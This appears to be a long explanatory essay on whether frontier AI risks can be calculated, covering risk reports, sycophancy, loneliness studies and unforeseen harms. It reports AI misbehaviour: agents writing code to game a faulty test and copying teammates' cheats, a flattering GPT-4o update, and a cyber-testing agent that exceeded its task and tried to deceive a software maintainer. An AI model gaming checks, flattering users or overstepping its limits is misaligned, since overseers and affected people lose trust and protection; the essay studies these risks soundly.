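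Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

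The reason for agreeing matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being severely misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if misaligned, and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards. The product is about 0.09%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and nothing else changes, the product is 4.5%. An assessment that relies mostly on weak capabilities can go out of date within a few model releases, even if the developer's safeguards work as well as before.

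METR's November review found that the risk was low but that the early-warning threshold for automated research may have been crossed. Crossing it depended on whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the increase was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate that progress had sped up 1.97 times.

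No sensible estimate of catastrophic harm would change much between 1.97 and 2.03. A threshold makes that difference look decisive, and the statement "not yet" hides how small it is. Under METR's conclusion, too, a model can be past a warning threshold while the risk remains low. This supports the complaint by Murray's team that a capability threshold is not a measure of risk.

Outsiders can't easily check the November judgement because of the redactions METR disclosed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

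### What numbers and words can each do

Ratings in words let an assessor use evidence that has no obvious number, such as an alarming incident at another company. They are also less likely than a dollar figure to look more precise than they are. But they are hard to combine or compare. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 20%, the first will multiply two "low" chances and get 0.01%, while the second will get 4%, which is 400 times as high. They could disagree as widely over how much risk Anthropic had added when its rating moved from "very low" to "low".

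In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra also thinks that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests might mean only that training had taught the model to pass them. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

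Anthropic has partly done this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed many mistakes it could have kept to itself. A single number for catastrophic risk, without that detail, would have been easier to compare across companies but harder to criticise.

Murray and colleagues describe a middle course, proposed by Wisakanto and others, that places each likelihood in a broad band with defined odds, such as one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Assessors don't have to pretend to know the exact figure, and readers know what each label means. Assessors still need evidence about which band is right.

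That evidence is scarce for both approaches. Few studies have compared expert estimates of AI uplift with actual outcomes, and their findings are discouraging. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the forecast overstated novices' success about 1.8-fold without AI and about 5-fold with it. Judged by that trial, a threefold margin on each factor is not especially cautious.

Cyber attacks are the easiest place to improve on this, because they happen all the time. Murray and colleagues cite work by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. Rodriguez's team looked for the steps that use at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then estimated how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray's team also suggests checking its own method against yearly damage figures. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and the figures show no increase,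 its makers should find out why.

Smaller effects are harder to check. In the made-up scenario above, successful attacks rise from 10 to 36 a year. If victims reported them all, the increase would be obvious, but the records might not show whether AI caused it. More people might have turned to crime, or the targets might have neglected their defences.

For rare catastrophes, the records provide little more than an upper limit on their probability. If a certain kind of attack hasn't happened for 20 years, the rule of three puts its yearly chance below about 15%, with 95% confidence. That limit is far too high to be reassuring if the attack could kill millions. It is also based on years when attackers mostly had no capable AI.

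### Nuclear power and aviation

People who favour numerical risk models often point to industries that already use them. Murray and colleagues argue that nuclear power and aviation moved over time from describing risks to quantifying them because numbers helped people choose between safety measures and set limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

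A lack of past accidents doesn't by itself rule out a calculation. Reactor engineers estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by tracing the events that could lead to it, such as a pipe breaking and two pumps failing, and multiplying their chances. Where they have no records of an event, they ask experts to estimate its chance. Murray's team borrowed all of these methods.

Early nuclear estimates were also poor. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, a review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, but supported using the method to identify which accidents mattered. Defenders of AI risk models can fairly argue that the models' first estimates can be useful even if they are inaccurate.

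But reactor engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, even if no reactor has melted, because these are separate parts that many plants use. A language model has no such parts, since its abilities arise from billions of weights together. Nobody can look up how often a given ability fails and multiply the rates to predict what the whole model will do. Analysts can divide an attack into steps, as Murray's team did, but most of the figures for how AI changes those steps come from judgement.

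Nuclear reactors stay much the same for decades, so engineers have time to learn from small faults and correct their risk estimates, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. Analysts link risk estimates to benchmark scores so that they can reuse the estimates for new models. This works only if a given score indicates the same risk in the new model as in the old one, and differences in tools and training can change how much risk a score indicates.

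The aviation limit applies to aircraft failures, which aren't deliberate, whereas attackers choose when to act. If a company makes one kind of attack harder, attackers can switch to another, so the probabilities of different scenarios depend on one another. The numbers of attackers and attempts were among the factors on which specialists in the Delphi study differed most, and records of equipment failures could not have helped settle those differences.

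Even the older industries don't have a reliable estimate for every risk, as Butler and Finelli showed for flight software. An AI developer could follow Littlewood and Strigini's advice for such cases by not relying on estimates it can't support and by limiting the damage a model can do.

Both kinds of AI assessment also leave out much of what worries the public. Murray and colleagues don't claim their method works for harms that build up through long chains of effects across society, such as disruption of the labour market. Anthropic's risk report covers only catastrophes, so it does not rate the danger of job losses or misleading information.

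## Effects on society that appear only in use

Job losses and misleading information, which these assessments leave out, depend on much more than the model. A chatbot that writes good essays will change schools differently if a few students use it than if nearly all do. Teachers may respond by bringing back oral exams or no longer setting essays. The effects of AI also depend on what people use it for and how AI systems influence one another. A developer can test a model thoroughly without learning much about any of this.

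### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation examines the model and its parts. Human interaction evaluation examines how people use the system and how it affects them. Systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

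In the case of misinformation, testers can measure how often a model makes false statements. Whether readers believe those statements depends on who the readers are and how clearly the product labels AI-written text. Public trust in the news depends on other factors, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions that people listen to.

Weidinger's team borrowed this approach from safety engineering. Engineers once judged a system's safety by examining each part for possible failures and adding up the results. That worked for industrial processes with fixed steps, but it works badly when people and software can interact in many ways, because the interaction itself may cause the problem.

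An effect can also be too small to detect in individual users and still matter across a society. Suppose that using a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations. A simple trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, so detecting this one would take about 40,000 per group. If loneliness follows a bell curve and severe loneliness begins two standard deviations above the average, the share of severely lonely people would rise from 2.28% to 2.39%, or about 550,000 more people among 500 million users.

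When Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023, they found few that covered human interaction or systemic impact. They accepted that nobody may know a system's direct effects on society until after its release, but thought forecasts and experience with comparable technologies could give early indications.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before the release. Automated tests covered maths, programming and conversation, while safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with sensitive subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff tried the model by hand. The company also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

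The update did well in automated tests, and users in the trial liked it. Some staff thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. It finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to a copy of OpenAI's first statement on Longterm Wiki.

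The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like being agreed with. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A bigger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. The trial measured whether users liked the model, and flattery makes people like a model more, so adding users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Someone may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

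Flattery is largely a trait of the model that an ordinary test could have caught, and OpenAI said it would add such a test. But the harm it did depended on what people were using ChatGPT for. Flattery matters far more to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main concern of its safety work.

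### Companionship and loneliness

A grader can spot flattery by reading a conversation, but researchers have to follow users for a month to find out whether the users become lonelier in that time.

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

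On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that holidays or the season had caused both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of each. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more because they had become lonelier.

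The study gives better evidence about the differences between kinds of chatbot, because participants were assigned to them at random. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than those who typed, but the difference shrank with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text) and the researchers had to adjust for that.

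*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on Gallup's November 2026 survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

The survey estimates how common AI companionship is among young people, which the trial could not do. The average participant in the trial was 40, and most had never used a companion chatbot. But the survey can't show whether AI companions make people lonely or lonely people look for AI companions.

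A later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested cause and effect more directly by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The people who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the others, and were still less lonely two weeks after resuming. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The evidence on loneliness is moderate, since chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the initial one about 3% of the time.

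Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, as 84% said they used it most often for productivity. When they had to do without it, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. An analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. A developer worried about loneliness would naturally examine that 1.9%, and could miss an effect that comes from requests for help with a report.

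| Study | What the researchers did | What they could find out | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and topic | Whether some kinds leave people lonelier than others | Whether people would be less lonely without a chatbot |
| Gallup's survey | Questioned young people in 16 countries | How common AI companions are, and whether their users are lonelier | Whether the companions cause the loneliness |
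| Zhao and colleagues | Had existing users stop for two weeks | Whether giving up AI makes a user less lonely | What would change if everyone gave it up |

The last gap would be hard to close with any trial of this size. Zhao's participants stopped using AI while most people around them presumably kept using it. If a whole office stopped, more colleagues would ask for help and perhaps more would be willing to give it, so the effect could be larger. It could also be smaller if everyone was too busy to help.

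### Agents that copy one another

AI systems can also affect each other's behaviour. Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents that share files and build on one another's work, but testers have mostly examined agents one at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them.

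The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty and would reject correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

When agents built on one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer that tested these agents working alone would expect about 70 in 1,000 to cheat. If all 1,000 saw an accepted cheat, about 940 would, even though the model and the rule against cheating had not changed.

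Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. One explanation is that the record showed agents how to cheat, as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, but the teammate's code was a working example of how to pass it.

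Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheater was planted to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after the same three rounds.

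The results varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures are a poor guide to how often cheating would start in a real company. But they are strong evidence that a rate measured on agents working alone can be badly wrong for the same agents in a team.

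Developers can also test interaction among agents before release, now that they know to look for it. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see each other's graded work. A laboratory can run 256 agents fairly cheaply, but it can't reproduce a school system or a labour market. Evaluators would still have to guess which models people will combine and what the agents will be able to see.

### Effects before release

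Much of the argument for testing models before release rests on the assumption that they have no effect on the public until then. On two occasions in 2026, a model affected the public before its release.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. To see the models' full abilities, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the person responsible for approving it, but that person refused.

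Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the actions in those nine runs affected real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert. Its staff noticed the behaviour only when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour had begun.

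The rate of nine runs in 43, or 21%, is not an estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits, and AISI couldn't be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 was not entirely unreleased, since selected organisations could already use it by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

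AISI had allowed internet access in such tests for earlier models, when it judged the risk acceptable, and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It has since tightened its controls and begun to add monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Testers can prevent this kind of effect because they can decide what a model can reach.

The other case arose without contact between a model and the public. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

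The US government had issued warnings three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a National Security Agency notice called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

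*Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove ownership, lost about 20% of its value in a week. The news can't account for all of its recent losses, because the price had been falling since early September and was down by more than 40% since then. The companies' reassurance had little lasting effect; the Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin rose by about 3% but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

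The investors who sold didn't know whether the weaknesses affected Bitcoin. Their decisions depended on rumours, the wording of official notices and what they thought other investors would do. Even a perfect measurement of the models' ability in cryptography would not have let anyone predict the price.

The tests were also useful before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in several years, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, and the government urged others to hurry too. If the companies had released the models without testing them for this ability, criminals might have found the weaknesses before anyone had begun to prepare.

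### What staged release and monitoring can foresee

People who consider AI's risks manageable can accept all these cases and reply that developers don't have to foresee everything in a laboratory. They can release a model to a few people first, run trials with real users and watch how use develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for shifting the emphasis from tests before release to staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

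Companies already release some capabilities in stages. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Developers can learn from such a stage how useful the model is to people defending their systems, but they learn less about how criminals would use it, because criminals are not among the trusted testers.

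Staged release works best for effects that add up one user at a time. Suppose a new model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A release to 500 million people would harm about 5,000 in the first week, while a pilot with 1% of them would harm about 50. If the developer noticed those 50 cases, it could stop the release and forecast fairly well the harm at full scale.

Forecasts from a pilot release fail for effects that depend on users interacting with each other. If a developer gives a model to 1% of people at random, only 0.01% of encounters between two people will involve two users (0.01 × 0.01). A full release multiplies the number of users by 100 but the number of such encounters by 10,000. A problem that arises when one person's AI agent negotiates with another's could therefore be almost invisible in the pilot but common soon after full release.

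A developer could give the model to everyone in a few schools or companies and to nobody in others, so that researchers could see how teachers and managers adapt. But the researchers would be comparing perhaps ten schools with ten others, which differ in many ways unrelated to AI. For some systems, even this comparison is impossible. There is only one Bitcoin market, for example, so nobody can test an announcement on a tenth of it.

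Social effects can also take longer to appear than a pilot lasts. Fang and colleagues warned that four weeks may be too short to capture the long-term effects of using a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues published their results almost four years after ChatGPT came out, and the effect they measured was already widespread. They studied people who already relied on AI in their daily lives, so researchers could not have run the experiment before release, when nobody had a habit to give up.

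Usage data arrive much faster, but they cover only what happens inside the product. OpenAI can see that someone asked ChatGPT to improve a report, but not that the same person used to ask a colleague for that help. Usage data also leave out people who are affected by a product but don't use it, such as the software developer whom the Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive in AISI's test.

Problems that a company detects after one release can help it foresee problems with the next. OpenAI can now test every update for flattery, and it could have started earlier if it had acted on the growing number of people asking for personal advice. Researchers who know that AI can replace conversations with colleagues can look for that effect in the next product. Monitoring therefore helps to predict effects that recur, but when a new kind of effect appears, it mostly limits how long the harm continues.

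The value of that limit depends on whether anyone can undo the effect. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within days, but some people had already acted on the newer version's advice. A school that has spent three years rebuilding its courses around AI can't go back so easily, which illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma of control. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their cryptographic methods secret, they can't prevent another laboratory from finding the same weaknesses.

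## Whether unlisted outcomes defeat calculation, and whether AI remains an experiment

None of OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update measured flattery, which turned out to be the serious problem. People who doubt that the risks of AI are calculable generalise from cases like this, arguing that if analysts leave the worst harm off their list, their estimate of the total risk will be far too low.

### Losses that nobody has imagined

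*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection for frontier AI by comparing AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to detect it, so they mainly have to find out how likely it is at a given dose. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Analysts of frontier AI don't yet know which harms to count.

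Carpenter and colleagues start from a formula that insurers use for total losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of harmful events by then, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each event. In the simplest version, events happen at random at a constant average rate, and the size of one loss doesn't help predict the size of the next.

If a certain kind of disaster happens, on average, once every five years and costs $5 billion, an insurer should expect two disasters and $10 billion of losses in ten years. It also has about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of seeing no disasters in that time. An insurer with good records can estimate both averages from past claims. Without records, it needs at least a description of the disaster to estimate what it would cost.

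Carpenter and colleagues divide harmful events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. The total loss is the sum of the losses from all three. Analysts can estimate losses from observed events using records and from imagined events using expert judgement, but they have no basis for estimating losses from unimagined events, which could be trivial or larger than the other two combined.

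Analysts who rely only on records also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. A town makes this mistake if it builds its flood wall only as high as the highest recorded flood.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose to reduce the number of possible outcomes that nobody has imagined by having one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. The organisers would add the results to a running estimate of the total risk, publish that estimate with the scenario, and repeat the process with a new scenario.

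Something similar already exists for terrorism. A US government insurance programme required insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded in Atlanta, although no such attack had ever happened. The scenario specified the street corner, the time (11 a.m. on 19 September 2023), the amount of explosive, the wind and the contaminated area.

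The detail makes the estimate possible, because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers downwind of a street corner but can do little with "a terrorist attack that involves AI". Keeping the writers and underwriters apart also helps prevent exaggeration, because the person who wrote a frightening story doesn't decide how likely it is.

However, the Atlanta exercise was mainly about how large the losses would be, and Carpenter and colleagues also want to know how likely each event is. For AI, the likelihood is probably harder to estimate. Insurers know a lot about what buildings cost, but they have no comparable records for estimating how often people will try to build a weapon with a language model's help.

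Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare their method with analysis that ignores scenarios. If an analyst who writes no scenarios would notice an imagined risk with probability π, their estimate of the yearly loss will on average be too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss from each. If the risk costs $100 million a year on average and the analyst has a 30% chance of noticing it, the average shortfall is $70 million.

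This result depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out to zero, and they may not. If underwriters overestimate what people can do with AI, as the forecasters in Hong's laboratory trial did, each new scenario adds to the error. Carpenter and colleagues accept that alarmed underwriters could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason, especially in the early rounds.

They also acknowledge that disasters may come in clusters, since one successful attack can inspire others, and that writers tend to imagine disasters like those they already know. An AI system trying to avoid detection might even choose actions that people hadn't imagined. Some scenarios would then have to stay secret, making it harder for experts to learn from one another.

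The estimate leaves out events that nobody imagined, however many rounds there are. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. But a scenario can be useful even if its estimated probability is wrong. City officials who have studied the Atlanta case can plan an evacuation without agreeing on how likely the bomb is.

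### The casino and the jungle

Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, gave the name "tuxedo fallacy" to the mistake of acting as if we had reasonably reliable probabilities for every possible outcome. The name refers to what people wear to a casino, according to reatch's *The Tuxedo Fallacy*. A roulette player nearly has such probabilities, but someone who walks into an unfamiliar jungle doesn't know the odds of meeting a dangerous animal, or even which animals live there.

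Hansson thought probabilistic risk analysis was useful as long as other methods supplement it, so that people don't ignore dangers they can't put a number on. He argued that traditional safety factors and multiple safety barriers deal with uncertainty better than probabilistic analysis does. For example, a lift cable built to hold several times the expected load may also withstand an overload from a cause that nobody considered.

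A similar barrier for AI would restrict what a model can reach. If the UK's AI Security Institute had run its cyber tests on machines with no internet connection, the agents could not have tried to deceive an outside software developer. The institute wouldn't have needed to foresee that deception or estimate its probability.

Barriers make safety less dependent on a complete list of dangers, but they also have drawbacks. Cutting off the internet would have made the institute's tests less revealing, and an assistant that can't read email or edit files is much less useful to its owner. Deciding which barriers are worth having therefore requires some estimate of how bad the harm could be. Croy made the same point against Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

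### A probability for "something else"

Supporters of calculation can reply, following Kaplan and Garrick, that an analyst can always supply a probability. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the twentieth century, treated a probability as a person's degree of confidence, shown by the bets they would accept. On this view, an analyst can add "something else" to the list of outcomes and give it a probability of, say, 5%.

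The number can't be completely arbitrary. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), trace to Ramsey an argument that degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. Imagine someone who is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50% confident that it won't. By their own estimates, they should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. If they buy both, they spend £1.10 and get back £1 whatever the weather. People whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, are safe from this kind of guaranteed loss.

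The betting argument also gives analysts a reason to assign some probability to outcomes they haven't listed. If they give the listed outcomes a total probability of 100%, they should be willing to bet everything they own, for a tiny prize, that nothing else will happen, and hardly anyone would take that bet on a new AI model.

But coherence is a weak test. One analyst might give "something else" a probability of 1% and another 40%, and both would be coherent if their other probabilities added up to 99% and 60%. Calibration is a stricter test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this because they make a forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained.

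AI analysts could try to build a similar record. Before each release, they could list the problems they expect and estimate the chance that a serious unlisted one will appear within a year. If they put that chance at 5% each time and such a problem appeared after 6 of 20 releases, their estimate would look much too low. The record could therefore provide evidence of how often surprises happen, even though nobody can say in advance what they will be.

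Someone keeping the record would have to decide whether each event had been on the list, and people could reasonably disagree about whether "criminals misuse the model" covers a crime that nobody had thought of. The record could also underestimate future surprises if new models produce them more often than old ones. And a record of common surprises would help little in estimating the chance of a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand releases.

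Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't measure the size of the harm. An unlisted event with a 5% chance of happening each year adds $50,000 to the expected yearly damage if it would cost $1 million, and $50 billion if it would cost $1 trillion. In the made-up cyber scenario that showed how Murray's four factors multiply, the expected damage was $43 million a year. The expected damage from "something else" could be negligible beside that figure or more than a thousand times as large.

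A bare 5% also differs from what many readers expect in a risk analysis. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson pointed out that technological risk analysis normally interprets a probability as an objective frequency or tendency, not merely as a degree of belief. The forum post *Risk and uncertainty* rejects a sharp division and argues that the basis for a probability can be anywhere from extremely poor to extremely good. That is a sensible correction, but the basis for the 5% is still close to the poor end.

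### Surprises within the listed outcomes

A line for "something else" also misses some surprises. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give an example based on events in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. She lists two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't. One of them must be true, so nothing is left for "something else". Yet she has overlooked the possibility that the moth will also eat native plants.

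This kind of oversight can reverse a decision. Suppose destroying the cactus has a value of 10, a failed release has a value of −2 and doing nothing has a value of zero. If the moth has a 90% chance of eating the cactus, releasing it has an expected value of 8.8 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2). If a moth that eats the cactus also has a 30% chance of becoming a pest, which would subtract 40, the expected value falls to −2, even though the chance that the moth eats the cactus is still 90%. In reality the moth destroyed the cactus, but some other species introduced to Australia to control pests turned out badly.

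Steele and Stefánsson call this a refinement, because the new possibility splits an old one into finer cases. They call it an expansion when the new possibility lies outside all the old ones. For example, a tenant who has considered only whether the rent will go up or stay the same may realise that the landlord could sell the flat. Listing "something else" as a possible outcome can cover an expansion but not a refinement. OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o was partly a missed refinement, because the company hadn't properly considered that users might like the update and still be worse off.

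Analysts can always make a list of outcomes complete by wording it broadly enough, as in "the release causes serious harm" and "it doesn't". But to estimate the probability of serious harm, they will think of particular ways it might happen, and the estimate will be less accurate if they forget an important one.

The standard theory offers limited guidance on how to respond to a newly noticed possibility. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the theory's rule for learning is roughly to leave alone any probability that the new information doesn't directly affect. That rule is precise when someone learns that a possibility they had already considered is true. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a model with a catch-all outcome but prefer a different one, and accept that noticing a new possibility can change a person's beliefs in radical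 and unpredictable ways.

They argue that people learn from experience which situations tend to produce surprises, and can plan for them without knowing what they will be. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposed way to reduce climate change. Even its supporters admit that nobody can yet predict the consequences of using it on a global scale, so it is reasonable to expect more surprises from it than from a bridge of a familiar design.

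An AI developer could use this kind of reasoning to choose between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only through its own servers. Even if the listed risks were equal, the expectation of surprises would favour the servers, because the developer could still withdraw access. The developer can reach that conclusion without estimating the unlisted harm. But it would need an estimate to decide whether the extra safety outweighs the benefits of open weights, and Steele and Stefánsson's theory doesn't provide one. They mainly wanted to establish what makes such reasoning rational, and did not offer a procedure for every decision.

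### Regulation that allows for ignorance

White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, want regulators to take this into account deliberately. They use the term "non-knowledge" for an understanding of one's own ignorance that can guide decisions. They describe three limits on what people can know about AI:

- Developers can't learn everything about how a system will behave before they release it, because testing takes time and money and because trained neural networks are so hard to understand.
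- Research that answers some questions usually reveals others.
- Some possibilities stay unknown until they happen.

In one of their examples, a student trained an image-recognition program to tell photographs of animals from other photographs. The program seemed to work, but it had learned to detect the blurred backgrounds that photographers often use for animals. Someone who tested it only on similar photographs could have missed the problem.

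White and Lidskog recommend more research on how AI fails in real settings. Because some surprises will remain, they also want organizations that use AI to have ways to limit the damage. For instance, a hospital could keep a way of working without the system. They argue that social scientists should take part while staying independent of the industry, and that some systems, such as predictive policing, may not be worth improving.

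They wrote before ChatGPT came out, and developers have since become better at forecasting some kinds of behaviour before release. OpenAI's replay of old conversations is an example, and it shows that the first limit can change. The third will always remain, so it is a poor guide to how strict a regulator should be. If unknown possibilities were reason enough to refuse permission, a regulator would have to refuse every new product. A regulator needs to know where ignorance is greatest and where a surprise would be hardest to reverse.

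### Clinical trials with known risks

The ethical argument for treating a release as an experiment may hold even if people can calculate a new model's risks. They might still need the protections that experimental subjects receive. Clinical trials are experiments, although Van de Poel notes that their risks are usually better known than those of new technologies, or at least that doctors know the possible effects even when they lack reliable probabilities. Even when researchers compare two approved drugs whose side effects doctors have recorded for years, they have to ask the volunteers for consent and let them leave.

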